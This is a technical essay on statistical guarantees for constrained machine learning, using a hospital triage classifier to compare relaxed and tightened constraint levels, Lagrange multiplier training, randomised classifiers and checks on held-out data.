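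Suppose H contains two classifiers. Classifier a has no false alarms and misses exactly 10% of the sick at hospital 1. Classifier b flags everybody, so it misses nobody and has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Both meet the constraint, and P* = 0. Training returns a if a misses at most 10% of the sick patients in the sample, and b otherwise. The measured rate for a is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. The probability that a passes is 58% with 100 sick patients, 53% with 600, and 50.3% with 86,400. More data brings the measured rate closer to 10% but doesn't make it more likely to be at or below 10%.

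A constraint is active if the best model sits exactly on its limit. If the limit is a 10% miss rate and the best model is exactly at 10% in all four hospitals, it passes on all four independent samples of 86,400 patients in only 6.4% of draws. With m active constraints and independent samples, the probability of passing them all is about 2^(−m), or about one in a million for 20 hospitals.

The full class of linear classifiers can fail in the same way. Suppose 19 of the 20 measurements are the same for everybody. The last one is 2 for 90% of sick patients, 0 for the other 10%, and 1 for all healthy patients. A linear classifier can only flag the patients on one side of a cut-off, or everybody, or nobody. Classifier a flags only those with a reading of 2. If more than 10% of the sick patients in at least one hospital's sample have a reading of 0, only the classifier that flags everybody passes.

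### The missing step in the published theorem

The example with two classifiers contradicts Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem that constrained empirical risk minimisation is a PACC learner for every class with a finite VC dimension. They prove near-feasibility step by step, but for near-optimality they write only that it follows "immediately" from uniform convergence. It does follow if h* satisfies the constraints on the sample, but they don't show that it does.

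In their later paper, Chamon and colleagues state that the procedure is generally not a PACC learner, and give an example in which it is almost surely wrong. Each model is a pair of weights (θ_1, θ_2), and H contains only (1, 1) and (1, 0). The objective is the average absolute value of θ_1x_1 + θ_2x_2. In half of the cases, x is (τ, −τ), with τ uniform between −1/2 and 1/2. In the other half, x is (0, α), with α uniform between 0 and 1/4. For (1, 1), the two terms cancel in the first half of the cases, and the objective is 1/16. For (1, 0) it is 1/8, so (1, 1) is better.

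The two constraints are that −θ_1 + τθ_2 must average at most −1, and that θ_2 − τθ_1 must average at most 1. The true mean of τ is 0, so both models meet both constraints, but (1, 1) has no room to spare. On a sample, the average τ̄ takes the place of 0. The model (1, 1) then passes the first constraint only if τ̄ ≤ 0 and the second only if τ̄ ≥ 0. Since τ̄ has a continuous distribution, it is exactly 0 with probability zero. The model (1, 0) always passes, so training returns it at every sample size, and its objective is twice the best value. (The paper gives the resulting error as 3/8, but its own figures imply 1/16.)

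Failure is certain here because both constraints use the same draws of τ. With a separate sample for each constraint, (1, 1) would pass about a quarter of the time. Chamon and colleagues also point out that under strict requirements, there may be no model that passes on the sample even when the true problem has a solution. This would happen about half the time if H contained only classifier a.

The theorem's broader claim, that every class with a finite VC dimension is PACC learnable, is still true for constraints on averages, but learning then requires a different training rule.

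### Three choices of level

Suppose the hospitals train with the levels c_i + s, where s can be positive, zero or negative, and suppose uniform convergence holds with tolerance ε for the objective and every constraint. A classifier that passes on the sample then has R_i(h) ≤ c_i + s + ε for every i. Conversely, any classifier with R_i(h) ≤ c_i + s − ε for every i is certain to pass, so training does at least as well as the best of these, up to sampling error in the objective. Write P*(t) for the smallest R_0(h) among classifiers with R_i(h) ≤ c_i + t for every i, so that P*(0) = P*. Then

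R_0(ĥ) ≤ P*(s − ε) + 2ε.

The table shows the three natural choices of s, with ε = 0.05 in the triage example.

| Level used in training | Limit on the true risk | Limit on the objective | Triage: training level | Triage: true missed-case rate | Triage: false-alarm rate within 10 points of the best classifier that misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_i + ε (relaxed) | c_i + 2ε | P*(0) + 2ε | 15% | at most 20% | at most 10% |
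| c_i | c_i + ε | P*(−ε) + 2ε | 10% | at most 15% | at most 5% |
| c_i − ε (tightened) | c_i | P*(−2ε) + 2ε | 5% | at most 10% | nobody |

Only the relaxed levels give a comparison with P*. To satisfy the PACC definition with ε = 0.05, the hospitals can halve the tolerance of the VC bound to 2.5 points and train with the limit on missed sick patients set to 12.5%. The classifier then misses at most 15% of sick patients, and its false-alarm rate is within 5 points of P*. This takes about 397,000 patients from each of the five populations.

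The tightened levels guarantee that the classifier truly meets the 10% limit. However, the guarantee on false alarms is almost vacuous in this example, because on many populations a classifier can avoid missing anyone only by flagging everyone. *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* (2018), which requires classifiers to treat similar people similarly, also compares its learner's accuracy only with that of a smaller class of approximately fair classifiers.

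No training rule that returns a single classifier from H can always keep the true missed-case rate to 10% and also come close to P*. The earlier classifiers a and b show why. In one possible population, a misses exactly 10% of the sick, so the rule has to return a to come close to P*. In another, a misses very slightly more than 10%, so the rule has to return b to meet the limit. For any sample size, the difference between the populations can be too small to detect from the data, and the rule will then fail often on at least one of them.

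The same argument applies to the two-sided definition of near-optimality, which also forbids an objective far below P*. Chamon and colleagues object to relaxed levels because such levels can admit models that violate the true constraints and have an objective below P*. But in the second population only b meets the limit, so P* is 1, and a rule violates the two-sided definition if it returns a. No rule can satisfy this definition on both populations unless the definition allows a large fixed error, as Chamon and colleagues' version can. The one-sided definition makes more sense for the hospitals, since an unexpectedly low false-alarm rate is harmless as long as the missed-case rate is within the stated tolerance.

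### The proof with relaxed levels

In *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) include the step that the PACC proof leaves out. In the triage example, their constraint requires the missed-case rates of men and women to differ by at most γ. Let B_1 and B_2 be the uniform-convergence tolerances for sick men and sick women, and B_0 the tolerance for the objective. They train with the relaxed level γ + B_1 + B_2.

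The proof first notes that the measured gap between the two rates is within B_1 + B_2 of the true gap, for every model in H. Every model that is truly fair therefore passes on the sample, including the best one, h*. They then split the excess risk of the trained model into three parts:

R_0(ĥ) − R_0(h*) = [R_0(ĥ) − R̂_0(ĥ)] + [R̂_0(ĥ) − R̂_0(h*)] + [R̂_0(h*) − R_0(h*)].

The first and last parts of the excess risk are at most B_0 each. The middle part is at most zero, because h* met the constraints on the sample and ĥ has the lowest sample risk of all the models that did. The excess risk is therefore at most 2B_0. The measured gap of ĥ is at most γ + B_1 + B_2, so its true gap is at most γ + 2(B_1 + B_2). If the permitted gap is 5 points and each group's tolerance is 1.25 points, the hospitals train with a limit of 7.5 points on the measured gap, and the true gap is at most 10 points.

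In *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, Oneto, Donini and Pontil extend the proof to many groups and to numerical outcomes, which they divide into ranges. They limit the sum of the differences over all pairs of groups, so the allowance in the training level grows with the number of pairs. Their printed formula for that level uses the whole failure probability δ, but the proof needs the smaller share that each bound receives. Oneto and Chiappa (2020) repeat the formula in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, so a developer should replace δ with that share before using either version.

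Agarwal and colleagues relax each constraint by its own error bound, so small groups get a larger allowance. Their optimiser finds an approximate solution whose measured error is up to 2ν above that of the best fair classifier, where ν is the accuracy of the optimiser. The final guarantee includes this 2ν.

The inclusion step can fail if the developer trains with a substitute for the real constraint. Error rates are hard to optimise, so in practice Donini and colleagues limit the difference between the two groups' average scores. They show that the measured gap in missed-case rates exceeds this difference by at most an amount the developer can calculate from the sample, so the substitute still gives an upper limit on unfairness. But the classifier with the lowest error among those with similar missed-case rates may have quite different average scores in the two groups, and then it doesn't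 meet the substitute constraint.

### A smaller relaxation

Relaxing the levels by the full VC tolerance is more than the proof needs. The best classifier h* depends on the populations and not on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single fixed model applies to it, even though nobody knows which model it is. The levels have to rise only by

η = √{ln(1/δ′) / (2N)},

where δ′ is the share of the failure probability for each of these new bounds. Woodworth and colleagues use a relaxation of this kind when they train under a limit on discrimination, and its size does not depend on the VC dimension.

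With training levels of c_i + η, the guarantees become R_i(ĥ) ≤ c_i + ε + η and R_0(ĥ) ≤ P* + ε + η. The union bound now covers ten events, five for uniform convergence and five for h*, so each is allowed a failure probability of 0.005. With about 86,900 patients from each population, ε is 5 percentage points and η is 0.55 points. The hospitals set the training levels at about 10.6%, and the classifier misses at most 15.6% of sick patients. To reduce ε + η to 5 points, they need about 109,000 patients from each population, compared with 397,000 when they relax the constraints by the full VC tolerance.

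Chamon and colleagues also say that the necessary relaxation can rarely be estimated tightly. This criticism is fair for the VC tolerance, but η has an explicit formula and is small at these sample sizes.

The same reasoning improves the guarantee for tightened levels. If the hospitals train at c_i − ε, the classifier truly meets the limits, and its false-alarm rate is at most P*(−ε − η) + ε + η. With 86,900 patients from each population, this bound is relative to the best classifier that misses at most 4.4% of the sick, rather than the best one that misses none of them.

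### The cost of a margin

Tightening every level by a margin t raises the best achievable objective by P*(−t) − P*(0). This increase depends on the population. Suppose only one measurement is informative, and at every hospital it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones. The best false-alarm rates are then as follows.

| Largest missed-case rate allowed | Best false-alarm rate |
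|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3% |
| 15% | 16.8% |
| 10% | 23.6% |
| 8% | 27.6% |
| 5% | 36.1% |
| 0% | 100% |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 9% raises the false alarm rate by 1.9 points. Lagrange multipliers measure this trade-off. A margin of 5 points raises the rate by 12.5 points and a margin of 10 points raises it by 76.4, because the last few sick patients look much like healthy ones.

In the example with two classifiers, any margin, however small, makes the result 100 points worse, because H contains no classifier between a and b. Because of this jump, training at exactly c_i fails in that example at every sample size. When P*(t) is continuous at t = 0, as it is for the normal distributions, P*(−ε) approaches P* as the sample grows, and training at c_i eventually comes close to the best classifier.

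A margin can also make the problem infeasible. If the limit were 3%, a 5-point margin would require a negative missed-case rate. A positive limit can also be infeasible when combined with other constraints. Suppose the hospitals also cap the false-alarm rate at 30%. With the normal distributions, some classifiers meet this cap and miss at most 10% of sick patients, but none meets it and misses at most 5%.

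Randomised classifiers make the cost predictable. Suppose some classifier h′ has slack s, meaning that R_i(h′) ≤ c_i − s for every i. Using h′ for a randomly chosen fraction t/s of patients and h* for the rest brings every constraint risk down to c_i − t or less. The cost of a margin t is therefore at most

(t/s) × (R_0(h′) − P*), for t ≤ s.

In the triage example, h′ can be the classifier that flags everybody, with a slack of 0.10. With a margin of 1 point, the hospitals would flag a random tenth of patients automatically and apply classifier a to the rest. This mixture misses 9% of the sick and has a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 100% for classifier b alone.

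If H includes such mixtures, the hospitals can find a model that meets the true constraints and is nearly optimal. For this bound to put the false-alarm rate within 5 points of P*, ε + η must be at most 0.45 points, which requires about 19 million patients from each population.

### Correcting the classifier after training

Woodworth and colleagues show that training under constraints measured on the sample, without a later correction, uses data inefficiently. For equalised odds, they construct a finite class and a population for which, with probability at least 1/2, the trained classifier has a true gap that grows with the logarithm of the number of classifiers. The selected classifier's gap is small on the sample partly by luck, and a larger class gives more chances for this to happen. By contrast, the number of records needed to test one fixed classifier for a gap does not depend on the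 size of the class.

Their remedy splits the data in half. It uses the first half to train a classifier with a slightly relaxed limit on the measured gap. It uses the second half to adjust two probabilities for each group: the chance of flagging a patient whom the first classifier flagged, and the chance of flagging one whom it did not. Suppose the first classifier flags 90% of sick men, 80% of sick women, and 20% of the healthy in both groups. One correction leaves the decisions about women unchanged, keeps 88.6% of the flags on men, and adds flags to 2.9% of the unflagged men. The corrected classifier flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups, but it achieves this equality entirely by making worse decisions about men.

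The adjustment involves only four numbers, so the complexity of H no longer affects the guarantee on the gap. Let α be the permitted gap, ε the permitted excess error, and P_min, as before, the population share of the rarest cell. The required number of records is of order

(d/ε² + 1/α²) / P_min,

where training alone would need order d/(α²P_min) to guarantee the gap. With d = 21, ε = 0.05, α = 0.01 and P_min = 0.05, and without constants, these come to about 370,000 and 4.2 million. The correction costs little accuracy. If a classifier's gap is at most α, some correction removes the gap completely and raises the error rate by at most α.

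The first step still has to include the constraint. Woodworth and colleagues give an example with one feature and a group label, in which half the people have a positive outcome. The group label agrees with the outcome in, say, 99% of cases and the feature in 98%. The most accurate classifier uses only the group label, so a correction can equalise its rates between the groups only by ignoring its predictions, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier that uses only the feature satisfies equalised odds and has an error rate of 2%.

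The hospitals could adapt this method to their own constraints by adjusting each site's offset on fresh records. The weights stay fixed, so the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality applies. Fresh records from about 25,400 sick patients per hospital are then enough to measure the missed-case rate at every cut-off at all four sites to within 1 point, with 95% confidence. Each hospital then chooses the highest cut-off with a measured rate of at most 9%, which guarantees a true rate of at most 10%. With the normal distributions above and the right weights, the true missed-case rate would be roughly between 8% and 10%, so the false-alarm rate would be at most about 28%, compared with a best possible rate of 23.6%.

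### When the sample size depends on the population

How much a margin worsens the objective depends on the population, so a sample size that is enough for one hospital group may be too small for another. This is why Rahimi and colleagues object to requiring a single sample size for methods that weight the constraints. Their error bounds depend on the slack, the largest s for which some model satisfies R_i(h) ≤ c_i − s for every i. They therefore use a weaker definition of PACC learning, which they call universal, where a large enough sample size must exist for every set of populations but can differ from one set to another.

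They also argue that earlier PACC results are of this kind, even those stated with one sample size for all populations, because the theorems assume some slack. Chamon and colleagues, for example, assume that one model meets the true constraints with a margin and that another meets the sample constraints with a margin. Rahimi and colleagues derive the second condition from the first for large enough samples.

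The slack can greatly change how many records are needed. Suppose the hospitals cap false alarms at 30% as well as missed cases at 10%. With the normal distributions above, the slack is about 2.1 percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 20,000 records from each of the five populations are then enough for the model with the most slack to keep at least half of it on the samples, with 95% confidence. If the average measurement in sick patients were 1.85 instead of 2, the slack would be only 0.5 percentage points, and the same guarantee would take about 370,000 records from each population. The hospitals could not tell in advance which figure applied to them.

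With relaxed levels, 109,000 patients from each population are enough for the triage classifiers, even when the slack is zero, provided the hospitals can solve the training problem. Training with relaxed levels also satisfies the one-sided definition that Rahimi and colleagues use, so their argument doesn't show that constrained learning always needs a sample size that depends on the population. They prove that no single sample size is enough for the class they study, even without constraints, but this is because that class can approximate practically any function. For a class with a finite VC dimension, the slack matters when the developer uses a method that relies on it or wants the true risks to stay within the original limits.

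## Training with Lagrange multipliers

The guarantees so far assume that the hospitals can find the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that meet the constraint levels on the sample. For a neural network, even finding a classifier that meets those levels can be difficult. Training software is good at minimising a single loss, so developers usually move the constraints into the objective and give each one a weight. Whether the trained network meets the constraints then depends on the weights they choose.

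### Fixed weights

Suppose the hospitals minimise R̂_0(h) + w_1R̂_1(h) + … + w_4R̂_4(h) with weights they chose in advance. If every weight is 1, a total of 0.40 could consist of a false-alarm rate of 10% and missed-case rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 30%. The training doesn't steer the individual rates towards their limits.

The right weight on missed cases depends on the patients. At a single hospital with the normal distributions used earlier, the informative measurement averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones. With a weight of 1, the best classifier misses 15.9% of sick patients. With a weight of 5, it misses 3.6% but also flags 42% of healthy patients. A weight of 1.76 gives a miss rate of 10%. If the mean in sick patients were 1.5 instead of 2, the same weight would give a miss rate of 13%, and the hospital would need a weight of 2.22 to bring it back to 10%.

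For some classes no weight works. Suppose H contains only three classifiers, and the limit on missed cases is 10%.

| Classifier | Missed-case rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lax | 20% | 10% |
| Moderate | 9% | 40% |
| Strict | 2% | 50% |

The moderate classifier is the best one that meets the limit. It beats the lax one only if the weight is above 2.73 and the strict one only if the weight is below 1.43, so no weight makes training select it. Chamon and Ribeiro warn that, in non-convex problems generally, a penalty may lead to a model that violates the constraints or performs unacceptably badly.

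### The alternating algorithm

The alternative is to let the algorithm adjust the weights during training. The Lagrangian combines the objective with the amount by which each constraint exceeds its level:

L̂(h, λ) = R̂_0(h) + λ_1(R̂_1(h) − c_1) + … + λ_m(R̂_m(h) − c_m), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The weights λ_i are the Lagrange multipliers. For fixed multipliers, minimising L̂ over h is ordinary training on a weighted loss, and d̂(λ) is the minimum value. If a model meets the constraints on the sample, every term in brackets is zero or negative, so d̂(λ) is at most that model's training objective. Each choice of multipliers therefore gives a lower bound on the lowest training objective the constraints allow, and the dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest bound.

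The dual problem is easier than it looks. For each model, L̂ is a linear function of the multipliers, and the minimum of linear functions is concave, so d̂ has no false peaks even when training the model is a non-convex problem. The amounts by which the trained model exceeds its levels also show which way to move the multipliers. Chamon and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Set all multipliers to zero.
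2. Train a model that comes close to minimising L̂ for the current multipliers.
3. Measure s_i = R̂_i(h) − c_i for each constraint.
4. Replace each λ_i with λ_i + ηs_i, or with zero if that is negative, and return to step 2.

The step size η is a small positive number. A violated constraint gains weight, and one with room to spare loses it.

Suppose the four hospitals have the normal distributions above, except that the mean for sick patients at hospital 1 is 1.8. The samples are very large, and η = 1. In the first round, the classifier flags nobody, so it misses every sick patient and each multiplier rises to 0.9. The second classifier misses 6.9% of sick patients at hospital 1 and 4.6% at the others, and flags 37.6% of healthy patients. All four miss rates are now below the 10% limit, so the multipliers start to fall. Eventually the multipliers for hospitals 2, 3 and 4 reach zero, and the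 one for hospital 1 settles at 1.99. The classifier then misses 10% of sick patients at hospital 1 and 6.9% at the others, and flags 30.2% of healthy patients.

### Multipliers as prices

The final multipliers show how much loosening each limit slightly would lower the false-alarm rate. Raising hospital 1's limit from 10% to 11% would lower the rate by about 1.9 points, close to the 1.99 that its multiplier gives for a small change. Raising the limit at any other hospital would not lower the rate, because those limits don't affect the choice of classifier. Barthakur and Chamon state the general rule that λ_i is the rate at which the best objective falls as c_i rises, provided that the primal and dual problems have the same value and the best objective is a smooth function of the levels. In non-convex problems the rule holds only approximately.

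The multipliers are large when the constraints can only be met with little slack. Chamon and colleagues show that if the losses lie between 0 and B and some model meets every constraint with slack ξ, the optimal multipliers add up to at most B/ξ. In the triage problem, the classifier that flags everyone has a slack of 0.10, so the multipliers add up to at most 10.

The weight a constraint needs can also change greatly during training. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a constraint on its loss under adversarial attack. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. The constraint seems to have steered the model towards a region where the constraint needed little further enforcement. A single fixed weight could hardly have reproduced this. Training under constraints took two to five times as many passes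 through the data as ordinary adversarial training.

### The near-PACC guarantee

In practice, developers search a parametrised family P, such as neural networks of a given size, instead of the full class H. Chamon and Ribeiro define near-PACC learning to allow for this. The output must still satisfy R_i(h) ≤ c_i + ε for every constraint, but the bound on the objective becomes

R_0(h) ≤ P* + ε_0 + ε,

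where P* is the best value in H and ε_0 is a fixed error that doesn't depend on the sample. For expected-value constraints, their theorem states that solving the dual problem on the sample achieves this under the following conditions:

- The losses lie between 0 and B, are convex in the model's output, and change by at most M times any change in that output. The objective loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
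- H is convex, so it contains every average of two of its models.
- P is PAC learnable, and for every model in H it contains one whose outputs differ by at most ν on average.
- Some model in P meets the true constraints with more than Mν to spare, and on every sample some model meets the measured constraints with room to spare.

The fixed error is then

ε_0 = (1 + λ_1 + … + λ_m) Mν,

with the multipliers of the true problem after tightening each level by Mν. To see where the formula comes from, take the best model in H for the tightened levels and replace it with its nearest neighbour in P. Each risk rises by at most Mν, so the neighbour meets the original constraints. Tightening the levels costs at most Mν times the sum of the prices, and switching to the neighbour adds at most another Mν to the objective.

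With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and multipliers that add up to 2, the fixed error is 0.03. More data reduces ε but not this error. A richer family reduces ν, but it usually has a higher VC dimension and so needs more data for the same ε. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore recommend simple families when data are scarce, and richer ones when data are plentiful or the constraints are strict.

Missed-case rates don't satisfy these conditions, because a 0/1 loss jumps between its two values. Chamon and colleagues later no longer required the losses to be convex. To apply their result to rates, they replace the jump with a smooth curve and make an extra assumption about cases near the decision boundary. In their theorem, the dual value on the sample differs from P* by at most (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ), where ζ is the largest uniform-convergence tolerance and Δ is a bound on the sum of the multipliers. The factor 1 + Δ therefore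 multiplies the sampling error ζ as well as Mν. With ζ = 0.05 and Δ = 2, sampling error contributes 15 percentage points to the bound, which more data can reduce.

### When only the average is certified

The three-classifier example shows what can go wrong without convexity. When the multiplier is below 2.22, training returns the lax classifier, which exceeds the limit by 10 points, so the multiplier rises. Above 2.22, training returns the strict classifier, which is 8 points under the limit, so the multiplier falls. The algorithm keeps switching between the two, and over many rounds it returns the lax classifier 4/9 of the time and the strict one 5/9 of the time. On average, these classifiers miss exactly 10% of the sick and flag 32.2% of the healthy, but a developer who stops at an arbitrary round may get the lax classifier, which misses 20% of the sick.

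Chamon and Ribeiro overlook this possibility in their proof. They argue that the model at the dual optimum must meet the sample constraints, since otherwise the multiplier of a violated constraint could grow without limit and make the dual value infinite. But as the multiplier grows, a different model becomes the minimiser. When the multiplier is 2.22, the lax classifier minimises the Lagrangian and violates its constraint, yet the dual value is only 0.322. The later theorem by Chamon and colleagues guarantees only that at least one of the minimisers is near-feasible. They also say that the result for their algorithm's last round concerns the value of the Lagrangian, and doesn't show that the last model is near-optimal or even approximately feasible.

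The average over rounds does have a guarantee, which follows from the update rule. Each λ_i starts at zero and gains at least ηs_i per round, so after T rounds it is at least η times the sum of the s_i. Rearranged, this means that

average of s_i over the T rounds ≤ λ_i / (ηT).

If the multipliers stay bounded, the average violation shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For four constraints and a sampling tolerance of 0.05, the theory of Chamon and colleagues requires η to be at most 0.025. With η at 0.025 and a final multiplier of 2, the bound on the average violation falls to 1 percentage point after 8,000 rounds. A classifier that picks one of the T models at random for each patient has exactly the models' average rates on the training data, and by uniform convergence its true rates are close to them.

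### Randomised classifiers and single models

Agarwal and colleagues search for a randomised classifier from the start. The Lagrangian is linear in the probabilities with which the classifier picks each model, so the primal and dual problems have the same value, even for 0/1 losses and an arbitrary class H. In the three-classifier example, the best mixture has a false-alarm rate of 32.2%, compared with 40% for the best single model.

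This method treats training as a game between two players. One picks a classifier to minimise the Lagrangian, and the other picks multipliers to maximise it, with their sum capped at B. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than ν by changing its choice. (B and ν here are unrelated to the range of the losses and the approximation error.) If the mixture of classifiers exceeded a constraint's allowed level by v, the second player could put all of B on that constraint and gain roughly Bv. The violation on the sample is therefore at most (1 + 2ν)/B, and the objective is within 2ν of the best.

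A higher cap gives tighter constraints but slower training. With B = 22 and ν = 0.05, the optimisation error is at most 5 percentage points in the constraints and 10 in the false-alarm rate. Training for the four hospitals takes at most about a million rounds, but the algorithm can stop much earlier because it measures the possible gains in every round.

A hospital that wants a single model can train one classifier for each point in a grid of multipliers and choose the one with the best trade-off. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, this method sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results were very close to those of the randomised method. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of independent weights. Equalised odds for four groups needs a six-dimensional grid, which Agarwal and colleagues found took too much computation.

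### Conditions for a single model

A very rich class of models can match a randomised classifier without randomness. For example, the hospital could use the last digits of a precise blood measurement to send about 4/9 of patients to the lax classifier and the rest to the strict one. A class is decomposable if, for any two of its models and any region of the input space, it also contains the model that uses the first inside the region and the second outside it. If no single input has positive probability, the attainable combinations of risks in a decomposable class form a convex set, so the primal and dual values agree. Chamon and colleagues use this fact in their non-convex theorem.

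However, a decomposable class is far too flexible for uniform convergence. Rahimi and colleagues argue that earlier work compromises by using one fixed class for both purposes, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. They instead use a space of smooth functions that can approximate the members of a decomposable class, and let the learner search a larger part of it as the sample grows. With enough data, the learner gets as close to the optimal value as desired.

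Even so, the constraints may remain violated by a fixed amount. Rahimi and colleagues show that the dual problem determines only an average of the constraint risks of several near-optimal models, and that there may be no single model in the space with those risks. They call the distance between this average and the risks of a single model the closure-realization gap. The gap is a property of the true problem, so neither more data nor a different algorithm for the same dual problem removes it. It is zero if the dual function is smooth at its maximum. In the three-classifier example, the dual function has a kink there, with a slope of 0.10 on one side and −0.08 on the other. Rahimi and colleagues' feasibility result also assumes that the trained models behave well as the sample grows.

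An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on violations, typically proportional to their square. With a penalty of 40 times the squared violation and a multiplier of zero, the lax classifier scores 0.10 + 40 × 0.10² = 0.50. The strict one also scores 0.50 and the moderate one 0.40, so training selects the moderate classifier, which no multiplier could achieve alone. A multiplier is still useful because the squared penalty is weak for small violations, adding only 0.004 for a violation of 1 point. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) apply this method to constrained learning in *AL-CoLe*. As Rahimi and colleagues point out, the method's guarantees need extra conditions on how the problem curves near its solution, and the developer has to tune the penalty, which can make training numerically unstable.

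### A second dataset for the multipliers

All these guarantees use uniform convergence for the constraints, so the number of sick patients needed still depends on the complexity of the model class. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) avoid this dependence in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. They train the model on one dataset and use an independent second dataset to measure the violations and update the multipliers. The second dataset then influences the model only through the values of a few multipliers.

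A simplified version shows why this helps. Suppose each of the four multipliers can take 100 values, and the hospitals retrain from scratch in every round by a fixed procedure. Once the first dataset is fixed, there are only 100⁴, or 100 million, classifiers that training could return. They don't depend on the second dataset, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each, and a union bound covers all of them at all four hospitals. With ε = δ = 0.05, the second dataset needs

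N ≥ [ln(100⁴) + ln(4/0.05)] / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 4,560

sick patients per hospital, compared with 86,400 under the VC bound. The number would be the same for a neural network with a billion parameters. It also covers every mixture of these classifiers.

The argument fails if each round continues from the previous round's model, because the result then depends on the whole history of multipliers. Complexity also still matters for the false-alarm rate, because the model is fitted to the first dataset. The bound shows that measured and true violations are close, but the algorithm still has to find a classifier or mixture with small measured violations.

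### The experiments of 2020

Chamon and Ribeiro tested their algorithm on the Adult dataset, where a small neural network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, reversing the recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8% of test cases. The share fell to 0.1% when they required each person's predicted probabilities to stay nearly the same after the reversal, and to 0.2% when they constrained the average change instead. They acknowledge that in this simple case, hiding gender from the model would also make it insensitive to gender.

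The per-person constraint gives each training record its own multiplier, so the multipliers show where the constraint was hard to satisfy. About 96% of them ended at zero. Married people, non-white people and people born outside the United States were over-represented among the people with the largest multipliers, which suggests the model had been using other attributes linked to gender.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, an unconstrained network classified 93.5% of test images correctly, but none after an attack that changed each pixel by up to 4% of its range. A network trained with a constraint on its loss under such attacks classified 88% of clean images and 85% of attacked images correctly, but only 9% when the attack was twice as strong. Training against attacks of varying strength gave an accuracy of about 87% on clean images and 67% against changes of up to 12%.

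These figures are test measurements, not certificates. Chamon and Ribeiro attach no confidence bound to the 0.1%, and the robustness results apply to one method of attack. They also updated the multipliers after each pass through the data instead of waiting for training to finish, so the convergence theorem didn't apply to their experiments. A certificate for the finished model would need a separate calculation, for example on held-out data.

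### Equality constraints

The multiplier for an equality constraint can be negative, so its update skips the step that replaces negative values with zero. A positive multiplier pushes the measured quantity down, and a negative one pushes it up.

Barthakur and Chamon show that the theory needs stronger assumptions for equality constraints. The near-PACC proof for inequalities works because a model that meets tightened levels still meets the original ones after a small change. Equalities can't be tightened this way, so they require the problem to stay feasible when every target moves slightly in any direction, on both the population and the sample. Their error bound also has an extra term for how far the set of acceptable parameters shifts when the constraints are slightly relaxed. Raw rates don't satisfy the assumptions because a finite sample allows only certain fractions, so their fairness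 experiments replace yes-or-no decisions with smooth scores.

In those experiments, on criminal records from the COMPAS dataset, requiring exact equality gave about the same disparity between groups as allowing a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 gave visibly different results. Another experiment used a classifier trained on 100 types of image, with zero loss required on each type. The multipliers showed which types were difficult, and their correlation with the error rates on test data was 0.89. The training errors didn't show this, because the network fitted its training data almost perfectly.

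### Pointwise constraints

If a constraint is pointwise, the best model that meets it under the true distribution always meets it on the sample too, because a requirement that holds for almost every case also holds for the sampled cases. But rare cases may be missing from the sample, so a worse model can also meet the constraint on the sample.

Boero and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimising (θ − 1)² when θ must be at most x for almost every x between 0 and 1. Since x can be arbitrarily close to 0, the true solution is θ = 0, where the objective is 1. On a sample, the solution is the smallest x observed. If x is uniformly distributed, 1,000 samples bring the objective within 0.006 of the true value, with 95% confidence. But if the probability of a value below x is about e^(−1/x) near zero, the error can be as large as 0.31 with 1,000 samples and 0.15 with a million.

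Each case z has its own multiplier λ(z), which measures how strongly its constraint affects the optimum relative to the probability of sampling z. Very large values mean that the solution depends on cases the sample is likely to miss. Boero and colleagues show that if no multiplier in the true problem exceeds γ, the sampling error in the dual value is at most 2ζ_0 + γζ, where ζ_0 and ζ are the uniform-convergence tolerances for the objective and the constraint.

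If the multipliers are too large, the developer can cap them at γ during training, which is equivalent to letting individual cases violate their limits with a penalty of γ per unit of violation. A lower cap improves the statistical bound but permits more violations. For non-convex families, Boero and colleagues again guarantee only that at least one minimiser of the Lagrangian satisfies the constraint for most of the population and has a nearly optimal objective. One error term in that guarantee has no bound in advance, but the developer can calculate it after training.

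One experiment applied the method to a model that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding task. Most of the training tasks came from the MBPP benchmark, and far fewer came from the HumanEval benchmark. With capped multipliers, accuracy on HumanEval was 10% higher in relative terms than with ordinary training, and accuracy on MBPP was 0.7% lower.

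## Checking the constraints on held-out data

A uniform convergence bound must hold for every classifier that training might have returned, so it requires tens of thousands of records. The hospitals need far fewer if they set some records aside before training and measure only the finished classifier on them.

### A finished model counts as fixed

If the held-out records were not used in training, we can treat the trained classifier ĥ as a rule fixed in advance. For any given training set, ĥ is one particular function, and the held-out patients, like future patients, had no influence on it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore holds for every possible training set, so it also holds when the training set is random.

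The VC term therefore disappears. To bound all four missed-case rates at once, each hospital needs about 880 sick patients, the same number as for a fixed rule, compared with about 86,400 under uniform convergence. As with the second dataset of Cotter and colleagues, the number doesn't depend on the complexity of H.

In return, the hospitals have to accept that the classifier may fail the test. A classifier trained on few records may miss 10% of the sick in the training data and 25% of those in the held-out data. The hospitals then know that they shouldn't use it, but the test doesn't help them find a better one. Passing also isn't evidence that the false-alarm rate is close to the best achievable, since a classifier that flags everybody always passes.

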